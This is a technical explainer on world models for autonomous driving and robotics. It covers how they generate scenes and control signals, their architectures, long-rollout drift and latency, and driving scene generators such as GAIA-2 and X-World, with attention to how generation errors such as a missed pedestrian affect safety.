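# World models that generate scenes and control signals for driving and robotics, and their safety

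## What a world model takes in and what it generates

In driving and robotics, a world model is a machine-learned model that predicts what will happen around a car or robot over the next moments, usually given an action the machine might take. Engineers use world models for scene generation, which produces the camera video or lidar scans that the machine's sensors would record in a possible future, and for control generation, which produces the trajectories or motor commands that move the machine. Researchers often use the same name for both, but an error in a generated video affects the physical world differently from an error in a motor command, and much of the safety question depends on that difference.

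### A car at a crossing, an arm and a cup

One example in this section is a car driving at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian crossing 20 metres ahead, with a van parked at the kerb. The other is a robot arm that has to lift a cup from a table.

The *state* is everything about the situation that matters to the task. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines it as covering the robot, the objects and the surroundings. For the car, the state includes its speed, how wet the road is and a child standing behind the van. For the arm, it includes the joint angles and the cup's position and weight. An *observation* is what the sensors return, which is always less than the state. The car's cameras don't show the child, and the arm has no reading of the cup's weight until it lifts the cup.

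The standard formalism for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its core as two rules: the next state depends on the current state and action, T(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ), and the observation depends on the current state, O(oₜ | xₜ). A learned model never has access to the state x, so it has to infer a substitute from the history of observations. This substitute is commonly a *latent*, a compressed numerical representation.

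An *action* is a control signal, such as a steering angle and brake pressure for a car, or joint commands and a command to close the gripper for a robot. A *policy* is the function that turns observations into actions, normally to reach a goal such as getting across town or putting a cup on a shelf. A *condition* is any input that guides generation, such as an action, a text prompt asking for rain at night, a map, or bounding boxes that fix where the other cars will be. A *rollout* is a sequence of predicted steps in which later predictions build on earlier ones, so a small mistake about a van in the first frame is still there in the thirtieth, and may be larger.

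In an *open-loop* test, a driving policy receives recorded video, and its actions don't affect what it sees next. If it fails to brake at the crossing, the car in the video still stops because the human driver stopped. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's actions affect the next observation, so if it fails to brake, the crossing gets closer. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to world models themselves. An open-loop model predicts from a real history, while a closed-loop model has to continue from its own output as a policy acts on that output. The paper reports that many models look strong in open loop but degrade sharply in closed loop.

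### Two distributions

With these terms, scene generation is sampling from

p(future observations | past observations, actions, conditions)

and control generation is sampling from

p(actions | past observations, goal).

The bar means "given". Both are distributions because the same past can lead to several futures; the child may step out or stay put. The most important difference is that actions are an input to scene generation but the output of control generation. In scene generation, somebody has to supply the actions, so an engineer can ask what the cameras would show if the car held its speed. Control generation may produce a brake command, but it doesn't produce any future observations to show what would happen after braking.

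Recorded drivers nearly always brake when someone is on the crossing. A model trained on their recordings can learn to associate a pedestrian ahead with the car stopping, and can then generate a view that comes to a halt whatever action it receives. It would still score well against held-out recordings. Yu and colleagues therefore insist on an interventional reading, p(future observations | history, do(actions)), where "do" means that somebody sets the actions from outside. The plain conditional p(future observations | history) only continues the habits of the recorded drivers, and a model can be good at that but useless for predicting what would happen if the car did something else.

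A model can also generate future observations and actions together. The chain rule of probability splits such a joint distribution in two ways, each of which needs its own simplifying assumption. The first split assumes that the instruction adds nothing to a prediction of the future once the past and the actions are known. The second assumes that the instruction adds nothing to an inference about the actions once the past and the future observations are known:

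p(future, actions | past, instruction) = p(actions | past, instruction) × p(future | past, actions)

p(future, actions | past, instruction) = p(future | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, future)

In *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call the two factors on the first line the policy and the *forward dynamics*, and the two on the second line *visual planning* and the *inverse dynamics*. For the cup, the first line means choosing a movement and predicting what the camera will then show. The second means generating a video of the cup rising and working out which joint commands would produce that video. They call models that couple the two outputs in either way *world-action models*.

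### How a planner joins the two

A planner chooses an action by comparing consequences. It starts from several candidate action sequences, which a policy may well have proposed. The world model generates a rollout for each candidate, a scoring function rates each rollout, and the planner picks the candidate with the best expected score. The car carries out only the first fraction of a second of the plan, then the cameras return a new observation and the process repeats. *World Models* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such driving system, Drive-WM, which generates video of possible futures from several cameras and plans using a reward model that rates them.

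At the crossing, one candidate holds speed and the other brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Holding speed puts the car on the crossing after two seconds, while braking stops it after 12.5 metres, 7.5 metres short of the crossing. If the rollout for the first candidate shows the child stepping out, braking ranks far higher. If it omits the child, both candidates appear collision-free, and holding speed ranks higher because it is quicker.

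Generating only the most likely future is not enough for planning. If a child steps into the crossing one time in twenty, the most likely rollout shows an empty crossing. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) therefore calls for planning to optimise over the whole distribution of possible states, including those in which the child steps out.

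On this account, the world model and the planner are separate. Zhang and colleagues state that a world model is not by itself a policy or controller, and Chu and colleagues exclude policy and reward from their definition of the model. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a policy can also act without a world model or planner. Such a policy avoids explicit planning over learned dynamics, which, according to Lu and colleagues, can require a lot of computation, be sensitive to the model's biases and be hard to combine with high-frequency control.

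### From game agents to video generators

Jürgen Schmidhuber had advocated learning world models with recurrent neural networks since 1990, but the term became prominent in 2018 with an agent that he and David Ha presented. According to Zeng and colleagues, one network compressed each image from the environment into a latent, a recurrent network predicted future latents, and a controller chose the actions. These early experiments ran in fairly simple simulated games. The model only had to predict well enough to support control, and nobody claimed that it reproduced the look of a world.

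The available data was a major reason the term "world model" later broadened. Yu and colleagues observe that video is plentiful, while recordings that show different labelled actions taken from the same starting point are scarce. Once video generators became good, predicting the next frames began to look like a plausible way to model the world. GAIA-1, a driving model from 2023, takes video, text and actions and generates driving video. OpenAI's Sora followed in 2024, generating realistic clips from text, and many people called it a world simulator. Yu and colleagues count at least six kinds of research object that are now called world models.

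### Four cases and the users of their output

Two domains and two jobs give four cases.

| Case | Output in the example | Who or what uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes | Camera or lidar views of the next seconds at the crossing | A training set, a test of a driving policy, or a planner |
| Driving control | Steering and braking for the ego vehicle (the one under control), or paths for simulated road users | The vehicle's actuators, or a traffic simulation used for testing |
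| Robot scenes | Video of the cup rising, tipping or slipping | A training set, a test of a robot policy, a planner, or a module that turns video into movement |
| Robot control | Joint and gripper commands | The motors |

The missing child shows why the last column matters. In a training set, the faulty clip is one of many, and an engineer can find and remove it before any car moves. In a test, the policy gets an undeserved pass, and any harm comes after release. A planner acts on the error within two seconds. In driving control, there is no clip to inspect, and the fault appears only as a failure to brake.

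The rows of the table are not fully separate. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reviews AVDC, a robot system that first generates a video of the task and then derives the arm's movements from the apparent motion in that video. If a cup in the video drifts a few centimetres to the left, the real gripper may well follow. The scene fault then becomes a control fault, and there is no planner in between to reject it.

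### The dispute over the name

Baraldi and colleagues use a conventional definition of a world model as a model that takes a current observation and a condition and predicts near-term future observations. But their list of world models for control includes RT-1, Octo and OpenVLA, three robot policies that take camera images and a goal and output arm commands. The review fits them under the definition by describing their output as future observations "in the form of sparse control signals". Its 2024 predecessor, which shares several of its authors, had already counted Decision Transformer, a model that generates actions in Atari games, as a world model.

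Most of the 2026 surveys define the boundary differently. Lu and colleagues class the same three systems as vision-language-action (VLA) models, which map images and instructions to actions "without explicitly modeling future state trajectories". Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish VLA policies from world-action models by whether the model predicts an observation along with the action. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds that, in training, VLA models learn only from recorded actions, while world-action models also learn from future observations.

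The wider usage has some merit. In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), World Labs co-founder Fei-Fei Li sorts world models into renderers that output pixels, simulators that output states and planners that output actions. A VLA policy fits the planner category quite well. *OpenWorldLib* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) treats VLA action generation as a capability that world models must support, and it excludes text-to-video generators, which have no perceptual input to interpret. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) describes a looser sense in which a network has an implicit world model if it encodes predictive regularities without exposing them as a separate function. For example, a policy that reliably slows its gripper just before contact has presumably learned something about contact.

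A policy such as OpenVLA forecasts, at most, the movement of the robot's own arm, and nothing about the cup. One could defend the phrase about sparse control signals on that basis, since Baraldi and colleagues count the robot's joint readings as observations, and a command to move the hand to a certain position is loosely a forecast of what the joint sensors will soon report. More importantly, the policy has no input for a candidate action, so an engineer cannot use whatever it has learned about cups to compare the results of two different movements. It also outputs no prediction that could be checked against the next camera frame. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* would reserve the name for systems that maintain an internal state, model how it changes and generate testable predictions, and these policies fail the testability requirement.

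The disagreement mostly concerns the list's robotics entries. Among the driving entries, MILE, GenAD, SEM2 and Think2Drive all predict future latent states before producing their driving output, so they qualify as world models under either usage. Some of the doubtful robotics entries have even less to do with prediction than RT-1 does. Eureka, for example, uses a language model to write reward-function code from a simulator's source code.

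Other researchers define the term much more strictly. *WorldFoundry* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026) requires a world model to keep a persistent state that every intervention lastingly changes and every new observation revises. A model fails this requirement if the rear camera shows an empty kerb after the car passes the van, even if the video looks perfect. For Tian and colleagues, visual plausibility is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of such a state. This standard is good for judging world models but awkward for defining them, because the label would depend on test results that often do not exist and would exclude the failing systems that safety engineers need to discuss. *World Models* (2026), a survey with the same main title as the 2024 review, instead proposes two terms. *Predictive world models* forecast states under actions and support decisions, while *generative world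 simulators* produce realistic sensor data but do not necessarily allow control. Yu and colleagues accept both a narrow and a broad reading, and object only when someone uses evidence gathered under the broad one to support a claim about decisions.

From here on, "world model" means a learned model that predicts future observations or states from past ones, usually given an action or another condition. A driving-video generator that loses track of a parked van is still a world model, though a poor one. A generator that works from text alone is not, because it takes in no past observations. RT-1, Octo and OpenVLA count as policies, but they belong in the comparison because they generate commands for motors. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter robot model built on a pretrained video generator, is a world-action model because it predicts video and actions jointly. Since Octo and RT-1-X, a version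 of RT-1 trained on data from many robots, are policies, the failure rates that Baraldi and colleagues measured for them do not measure how accurately any model predicts the future.

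## How the future is computed

One colour frame of 288 by 512 pixels contains 442,368 numbers, and a world model for driving has to predict several such frames per second. Most models therefore compress the frames first and predict in the compressed space. Models differ in how they predict, which affects how fast they run, how long a rollout stays usable, and whether they ever generate less likely futures, such as a one-in-twenty case in which a child steps into the road.

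### Compressing the frames

World models usually compress frames with an *autoencoder*, which pairs an encoder network with a decoder network that rebuilds the frame. The compressed frame may be a grid of continuous latents, or the encoder may replace each latent with the nearest entry in a learned table. This replacement produces a grid of discrete *tokens*, which play the same role as words in a language model.

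GAIA-1, a model from the driving company Wayve, represents video frames as discrete tokens. Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023) report in *GAIA-1* that the model's encoder reduces each frame 16-fold in height and width, so a 288 by 512 frame becomes an 18 by 32 grid of 576 tokens. Each token is one of 8,192 table entries and takes up 13 bits, which makes the frame about 470 times smaller than the raw pixels. The model trains on 26 frames at a time at 6.25 frames per second, or about four seconds of driving. These frames contain 14,976 image tokens. Each frame also has 32 text tokens and two action tokens, for speed and curvature, which bring the full sequence to 15,860 tokens.

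Wayve trained the encoder to match the features of DINO, an image model that learns without labels, so that tokens would capture categories such as "vehicle" or "road" more than fine texture. This makes prediction easier, but later stages can only estimate whatever the encoder discards. If the top of the child's head shows above the van's bonnet and fills part of one 16 by 16 patch, the token for that patch may not record it.

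Newer models often compress over time as well, so that one latent covers several frames. Ramanana Rahary, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models*, give the number of tokens in a clip as

N = (T/τ) × (H/s) × (W/s),

where T is the number of frames, H and W are their height and width, τ is the number of frames per latent and s is the spatial reduction. At GAIA-1's resolution, a 16-frame clip comes to 1,152 tokens with τ = 2 and s = 32, and also with τ = 8 and s = 16. The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter world model on both kinds of latent. Driving worked better with two frames per latent and coarse patches, while robot manipulation worked better with eight frames and fine patches.

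The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the camera. A moving car's whole view changes from frame to frame, so merging frames damages the motion. In video from a fixed camera over a table, almost nothing moves except the gripper and the cup, and coarse patches lose small objects. At two frames per latent, coarser patches made the robot videos 2.4 times worse on Fréchet video distance (FVD), which penalises implausible motion. The equivalent score for single images, FID, hardly changed, so checking only image quality would have missed the damage. The two domains also differ in their actions and scenes. The researchers expect wrist-mounted cameras, which move, to favour the settings that suit driving.

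### Predicting one token at a time

An *autoregressive* model generates a sequence by predicting each element from those before it. The chain rule of probability makes this exact:

p(z₁, …, z_N) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁).

GAIA-1's predictor is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 6.5 billion parameters. Its training minimises

L = −Σₜ Σᵢ log p(zₜ,ᵢ | earlier frames, earlier tokens of frame t, text up to t, actions before t),

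where zₜ,ᵢ is the i-th image token of frame t. The loss is large whenever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. To generate a frame, the model draws a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this 576 times. A separate 2.6-billion-parameter decoder then turns the tokens into pixels and fills in the missing frames to reach 25 per second.

The way the model picks each token affects the future it generates. Hu and colleagues found that always taking the most probable token produced futures stuck in a repetitive loop. Sampling from all 8,192 possible tokens sometimes picked one from the unreliable tail of the distribution, which pushed the model out of distribution. They therefore sampled only from the most probable tokens, such as the top 50. This keeps the video clean, but it may well also remove improbable but realistic events, such as a child stepping out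 from behind a van.

The method is also slow. At 6.25 frames per second, each second of video requires generating 3,600 image tokens one after another. Real-time generation would leave less than 0.3 milliseconds per token, not counting the decoder's time. GAIA-1 did not reach that speed in 2023.

### Removing noise

A *diffusion* model generates a whole frame, or a short chunk of frames, at once. Training starts by adding noise to real data:

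xₜ = αₜx + σₜε,

where x is the clean frame, ε is random Gaussian noise, and αₜ and σₜ set how much of each remains at noise level t. A network then learns to predict the noise. The loss, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self Forcing*, write it, is

L = E[wₜ ‖ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε‖²],

where ε̂ is the predicted noise, wₜ is a weight and c is the context, such as past frames and actions. To generate a frame, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

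*Flow matching* is a close relative that connects noise and data by a straight line, xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·ε, with t running from 0 (noise) to 1 (data). The network learns to predict the velocity along this line, x − ε, or the clean x, from which the velocity can be computed. Generation then follows the predicted velocities from noise to data. Many clean frames are compatible with the same noisy one, so the network predicts an average over them and the resulting path curves. Following a curve accurately takes many small steps. Ramanana Rahary and colleagues train the network so that one large step ends where two half-steps would, which lets their decoder work in one or two steps.

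They also tested a decoder without diffusion, which outputs a single video directly from the latent. Its videos were closer to the recorded pixels on average, but their FVD was 1.4 to 2.5 times higher. Many videos fit a heavily compressed latent, and direct regression returns their blurry average, whereas diffusion returns one sharp example. That sharp example can still be inaccurate. An empty kerb in a diffusion video may be a guess, made where the latent held no information about that part of the scene.

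Many recent video world models combine autoregression with diffusion. They generate video one frame or chunk at a time, using diffusion to sample each one conditioned on those before it. Most recent work on drift concerns these hybrids.

### Carrying a state forward

A *recurrent state-space model* keeps a compact running summary of the situation and may never draw a frame during a rollout. In the form that Oh gives, it has a deterministic and a stochastic update:

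hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ).

The first line computes a memory h from the previous memory, latent and action. The second samples the next latent, ẑ, from a distribution that depends on h. At the crossing, h can record that a van is parked ahead and that the car is moving at 10 metres per second, while different samples of ẑ can represent the child staying put or stepping out.

When a camera frame xₜ is available, an encoder uses it to produce a better-informed latent, zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). Training brings p, the distribution used without the frame, close to q, so that a latent ẑₜ drawn from p resembles the one the encoder would have produced. A rollout has no new frames, so the model feeds back ẑₜ in place of zₜ. A decoder can turn hₜ and zₜ into an image for training or inspection, but the rollout doesn't depend on it.

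PlaNet and the Dreamer family are the best-known examples, and Dreamer's agents learn their behaviour entirely inside such rollouts, according to the survey *World Models*. The main weakness is image detail. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier world models struggled to generate realistic futures because their representations had too few dimensions, and built GAIA-1 partly in response.

### Predicting embeddings instead of pixels

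*Joint-embedding prediction* goes further and removes the image decoder altogether. An encoder turns past and future frames into vectors called embeddings, and a predictor tries to get from one to the other. A typical loss is

L = ‖P(E(past), a) − sg[Ē(future)]‖²,

where E is the encoder, P is the predictor, a is the action and Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The "sg" (stop-gradient) prevents training from adjusting the target to make the task easier. Without some such safeguard, the encoder could map every frame to the same vector and achieve a perfect loss while learning nothing.

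Yann LeCun proposed this architecture as an alternative to generating observations, and Meta has since applied it to robot planning in V-JEPA 2. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) points out that such models keep the structure of a classical world model. The model doesn't have to predict the position of every leaf on a tree beside the crossing. But the training objective doesn't guarantee that the embedding retains information about the child, and the model generates no frame in which an engineer could look for her.

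The basic version also handles uncertainty poorly. With a squared-error loss, the best single prediction is the average of the possible embeddings, weighted by their probability. If the child steps out one time in twenty, the empty road gets 95% of the weight, and the average may not correspond to any real situation.

### Why long rollouts drift

If a model got each step right with probability 0.99 and its errors were independent, the chance of 100 correct steps in a row would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At GAIA-1's frame rate, 100 steps cover only 16 seconds.

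In practice, errors are not independent. In standard training, a model predicts each frame from real earlier frames, but in a rollout it predicts from frames it generated itself, which contain small flaws. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. Each flaw makes the input less like the training data, which makes further flaws more likely. If per-step accuracy fell steadily from 0.99 to 0.97 over the 100 steps, the chance of an error-free rollout would be about 0.13.

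Recovery pulls the other way. *LongForcing* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, treats a rollout as being in either a good or a degraded state:

bⱼ₊₁ = (1 − bⱼ)aⱼ + (1 − ηⱼ)bⱼ.

Here bⱼ is the probability that the rollout is degraded after j blocks of frames, aⱼ is the chance that a good rollout degrades in the next block, and ηⱼ is the chance that a degraded one recovers. With a = 0.01 and no recovery, 63% of rollouts are degraded after 100 blocks (the 0.37 calculated earlier is the share still good). If degraded rollouts have a 5% chance of recovering in each block, the degraded share levels off at about 17%. How much recovery helps depends on the error. A model may well sharpen a smeared road surface a few frames later, but once the child has disappeared from the history, nothing in the later frames would lead the model to restore her.

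Training on short clips can also fail to teach a model what should happen over a longer video. *LongForcing* proves that two models can agree on every short window of video yet never generate the same long video. For example, a parked van, equally likely to be white or blue, might go out of view for ten seconds. In one model's videos the van always returns in the same colour, and in the other's it always changes colour. Both models show a white van as often as a blue one in any five-second window, so no amount of training on five-second clips could distinguish them.

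### Training models on their own output

The standard training method, *teacher forcing*, gives the model clean, real frames as its history. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024) instead assigned every element of the sequence its own random noise level, so that the model learned to work from imperfect history. The resulting models could generate videos longer than the training clips, at lengths where the baselines diverged. However, random noise is a poor imitation of a model's own mistakes, because noise makes a child in the scene grainy, whereas a generated history may leave her out.

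Self Forcing addresses the mismatch by having the model generate a whole clip from its own earlier frames during training. The loss compares the distribution of finished clips with that of real ones. Huang and colleagues kept the computation manageable by using four denoising steps and limiting how far back the training signal travels. They then used VBench, a benchmark of video quality, to compare models that generate three latent frames at a time with models that generate one at a time and so feed their output back three times as often.

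| Training method | Three latent frames at a time | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 83.58 | 80.34 |
| Diffusion forcing | 82.95 | 77.24 |
| Self Forcing | 84.31 | 84.26 |

The first two methods lost 3.2 and 5.7 points, even though they used far more denoising steps, while Self Forcing lost almost nothing. This is good evidence that exposure bias caused much of the loss. But the test used short clips generated from text, and Huang and colleagues still saw quality fall in videos much longer than the training clips. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) describes the errors beyond that length as severe. To reduce them, it keeps the first frames permanently in memory as an anchor. This probably suits a robot at a fixed table better than a car, whose first frame is out of date within seconds.

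*LongForcing* trains on longer clips. In its smaller model, the earlier training stages use clips of 81 frames, and the final stage scores generated clips of 321 frames. In first-person interactive worlds, the score for following the user's actions over 60 seconds rose by 23.9 points, or 37%. The paper also shows example rollouts of up to 24 hours but reports no measurements for them.

*Clean Forcing* (2026) has the most relevant result for driving. It applies a correction to OmniDreams, a driving model with 2 billion parameters, that reduced measured drift by 60% but also reduced motion in the videos by 17%. On HY-WorldPlay, a model with a user-controlled camera, the correction reduced drift by 48% without a comparable loss of motion. An overall motion score can't show whether the driving videos lost flicker, which would make the correction a clear improvement, or the movement of pedestrians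 and cyclists, which would make the corrected model worse for safety testing.

Other work suggests that exposure bias is only part of the cause. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that colour shifts and blur persist even in models trained on their own output. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) points to memory, because Self Forcing trains a model to use its stored history but doesn't use later errors to train what it stores. *ABot-World-0* (2026) identifies the obstacle as computation, since using the full history of a long video takes too much of it. *Cycle-World* (2026) adds a second model that predicts backwards in time, and uses it both in training and to correct the video during generation.

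These methods may also make models leave out rare events. The loss behind Self Forcing's main results, which *LongForcing* also uses, is a reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. It averages log(p_model / p_data) over the videos that the model generates, so it heavily penalises unrealistic videos but barely penalises the omission of rare ones. A model that never generated the one-in-twenty future with the child but reproduced everything else perfectly would have a loss of only ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. GAIA-1's next-token loss would be infinite, because the model would give zero probability to an event that occurs in the data. Whether drift-resistant models actually lose rare events has to be tested, and neither VBench nor a drift score measures this.

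*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that the available remedies for compounding errors help but that none eliminates them. One remedy it lists is returning periodically to real observations. A car's planner does this whenever the cameras deliver a new frame, so its rollouts only have to stay accurate for a few seconds. Drift is a much bigger problem in a generated scene that tests a driving policy for a full minute, because there are no real frames to return to.

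### What real time requires

"Real time" usually means that a model generates video at least as fast as it plays. Self Forcing does this on one H100, a data-centre GPU, generating 17 frames per second for video that plays at 16. That is fast enough for a simulator but too slow for a planner. The car at the crossing has two seconds before it gets there, and a two-second rollout would take nearly that long to generate. During the 0.69-second wait for the first frames alone, the car would travel 6.9 of the 7.5 metres it has to spare if it brakes immediately. Self Forcing generates video from text and was not designed for driving, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale. The faster models of Ramanana Rahary and colleagues generate 29 to 58 frames per second for video that plays at 20, so a two-second rollout would take between 0.7 and 1.4 seconds.

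Compression over time adds a delay that faster hardware can't remove. Ramanana Rahary and colleagues break the delay between an action and its visible effect into

latency = τ/f + t_gen + t_dec,

where f is the frame rate and the last two terms are the times for prediction and decoding. A latent that covers eight frames can't be predicted until all eight actions are known. At 20 frames per second, that takes 400 milliseconds. In a closed-loop test, the policy therefore commits to eight actions before it sees the effect of the first, and the simulated car travels four metres in the meantime. With two frames per latent, the wait is 100 milliseconds. A planner avoids this term entirely, since it supplies the whole candidate sequence in advance.

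Designers can also trade image quality for speed. *Nano World Models* (2026) finds that fewer errors build up over a long rollout when the model uses more denoising steps per frame, but each step takes time. The model in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) predicts latents 10 times a second and renders video at 20 frames per second, so it makes only one prediction for every two frames.

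The table compares the four families but does not rank them, because its entries come from the designs and from separate experiments.

| Family | Speed | Memory | Image detail | Uncertainty | Stable rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive tokens | One pass per token; 576 per frame in GAIA-1 | Grows with the history; 15,860 tokens for four seconds | Good with a separate decoder | A probability for each token | Minutes in GAIA-1's example videos, with no drift score |
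| Diffusion | About 4 to 100 passes per frame or chunk | Recent frames, with older ones dropped | Sharpest | Only through repeated sampling | 60-second tests in 2026 |
| Recurrent state-space | One compact update per step | Fixed size | Low | A distribution over the next latent | Depends on what the state retains |
| Joint-embedding | One prediction per step, no decoding | Depends on the predictor | None | None in the basic form | Hard to judge without frames |

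Memory limits can matter even when a rollout looks stable. GAIA-1 uses a sliding window to generate long videos, so a parked van that has been out of view for more than about four seconds is no longer in the model's input. A recurrent state can in principle retain the van indefinitely, but only if the model has learned during training to use some of its limited memory for parked vans.

Explicit uncertainty is also less useful to a planner than it may appear from the table. A token model gives a probability for each patch of the image, but no single token stands for "the child steps out", so the planner still has to generate many futures and count how often she does. If she steps out in one future in twenty, 20 sampled rollouts miss her 36% of the time, and it takes about 60 to bring that below 5%. With two candidate actions, the planner needs about 120 rollouts per decision. A robot arm can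 often wait above the cup while its planner runs these rollouts, but the car moves another metre every tenth of a second. This is a strong reason to plan with compact states, even though engineers then have no video of the planner's predictions.

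## Generating driving scenes

A driving generator takes recent video from a car's cameras, along with instructions about what should happen, and returns video of what the cameras would show next. To test a policy at the crossing, an engineer might supply about a second of past video, an ego action (keep going straight at 10 metres per second), a road layout with a pedestrian crossing, a box marking the parked van, a sequence of boxes for a child who steps out from behind it, and the text "rain at dusk". *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Wayve's successor to GAIA-1 handles such inputs. *X-World* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a model that the carmaker XPeng uses to test its driving software.

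### How each input enters the network

GAIA-2 compresses each camera's video separately. A block of eight frames at 448 by 960 pixels becomes a grid of 14 by 30 latents, each holding 64 numbers. Encoding 48 frames from each of five cameras takes 12,600 latents, fewer than GAIA-1 used for 26 smaller frames from one camera. But each latent has to represent a patch of 32 by 32 pixels over roughly a third of a second.

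The world model is a transformer with 8.4 billion parameters. It keeps the latents of past frames unchanged, fills the future ones with noise, and removes the noise in 50 flow-matching steps. The conditions guide every step and enter the network in different ways.

The ego action consists of speed and curvature. GAIA-2 first puts each on a logarithmic scale:

symlog(y) = sign(y) · log(1 + s|y|) / log(1 + s|y_max|).

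For speed, s is 3.6 and the maximum is 75 metres per second. The car's 10 metres per second becomes 0.64, whereas simple division by 75 would give 0.13, so the scale leaves more room for differences at town speeds. The action then enters through *adaptive layer normalisation*. In each block of the network, the model normalises its features x and rescales them by amounts computed from the action a:

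x → γ(a) · norm(x) + β(a).

GAIA-2 uses adaptive normalisation to feed the action directly to every patch of every camera view, which makes sense because steering moves the whole view. Russell and colleagues found that the model followed actions more accurately this way than through cross-attention, which it uses for boxes. X-World also uses adaptive normalisation, and its actions include roll and pitch as well as speed and curvature.

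In *cross-attention*, each image patch produces a query q, and each condition supplies a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The patch receives a weighted average of the values, Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, with weights wᵢ proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where d is the number of entries in each key. A patch near the kerb can therefore draw mostly on the van's box. GAIA-2 describes each box by its position, orientation, size and category, and projects it into each camera's image.

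Wayve's engineers obtained the training boxes from an object detector and randomly withheld some of them so that the model would also work with incomplete lists. As a result, an engineer probably can't guarantee an empty lane by leaving out its boxes, because the model learned from scenes in which vehicles often had no box.

GAIA-2 takes the road layout as labels, such as the number of lanes, whether there is a crossing and the state of the traffic lights. X-World takes the positions of lane lines and road boundaries, and *HelloWorld* (2026) presents a 2-billion-parameter model that takes a high-definition map. Labels can specify that a scene has a crossing, but not that the crossing is 20 metres ahead of the car, so a test of stopping distance needs positions, or past frames that already show the crossing.

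GAIA-2 processes text prompts through CLIP, a network that maps images and text into the same space. During training, the model receives CLIP's embedding of the video frames, and at run time an engineer can substitute the embedding of a prompt such as "rain at dusk". X-World uses separate cross-attention branches for text, road users and road elements to reduce interference between them.

For unusual requests, such as a child running out, a model may follow the conditions too weakly. *Classifier-free guidance* strengthens them by computing the denoising velocity twice, with the condition (v_c) and without it (v₀), and exaggerating the difference:

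v = v₀ + w(v_c − v₀).

GAIA-2 normally runs without guidance, but for rare scenes its developers set the guidance scale w between 2 and 20. They can also apply guidance only inside a box in the image, so that adding a child, for example, doesn't distort the rest of the street.

### Keeping the cameras in agreement

The van may appear partly in the front camera and partly in the front-left one. GAIA-2 keeps the two parts consistent by having each patch attend to every camera's patches at the same moment, a total of 2,100 latents for five cameras. A second attention step connects each view to its own past and future. X-World also alternates between attention across views and across time.

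Both models also receive the position, direction and lens properties of each camera, which they add to the latents. The model in *ZYT-World* (2026) also receives the line of sight for each part of the image. It is built for a production car with four fisheye cameras and three ordinary ones, whose images overlap but have very different geometry.

The boxes also help the views agree, because each camera receives a projection of the same three-dimensional box around the van. But the networks only learn from synchronised recordings that views usually agree. They don't build one van and render it from several positions, so the views can still disagree. Agreement is probably least reliable for things that no box describes, such as a fallen branch.

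To generate longer videos, the model must continue from its own output. XPeng first trains X-World on 81-frame clips (6.75 seconds at 12 frames per second), using about 50 denoising steps per clip. It then uses Self Forcing to convert X-World into a model that generates video in chunks, with four steps per chunk. Zheng and colleagues show a 24-second rollout from all cameras without severe drift. Like GAIA-1, though, X-World keeps only a sliding window of recent video in memory.

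### The main systems

Vista, GEM and MagicDriveDiT date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. The table compares them with the more recent systems.

| System | Architecture | Inputs beyond past video | Sensors | Length and resolution | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista (2024, history) | Latent diffusion | Ego action | One camera | 30 s in a later test, with heavy degradation | Paper with image and video scores |
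| GEM (2024, history) | Generative video model | Ego motion, object motion, human poses | One camera | — | Paper with image and video scores |
| MagicDriveDiT (2024, history) | Diffusion transformer | Boxes, road map, text | Six cameras | — | Paper; later a baseline under the name MagicDrive-V2 |
| GAIA-2 (2025) | Latent diffusion, 8.4 billion parameters | Action, boxes, layout labels, text, camera geometry | Up to five cameras | About 2 s per window, extendable; 448 × 960 | Full design, examples and metrics over training |
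| GAIA-3 (2025) | 15 billion parameters | — | Cameras | — | Company claims |
| Cosmos driving models (NVIDIA) | Latent diffusion | — | Cameras | — | Paper on synthetic driving data |
| X-World (2026) | Latent diffusion, built on the 5-billion-parameter WAN 2.2 | Action, road users, road elements, text, camera geometry | Seven cameras | 24 s; resolution not stated | Full design; examples without scores |
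| Waymo World Model (2026) | Built on Genie 3 | Action, scene layout, text | Cameras and lidar | Not stated | Examples without scores |

The three most recent company systems are hard to compare because each company has released different evidence. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that GAIA-3 was trained on ten times as much data as GAIA-2 and cut rejections of synthetic tests fivefold. James doesn't explain what counted as a rejection, so it's hard to tell which faults became rarer.

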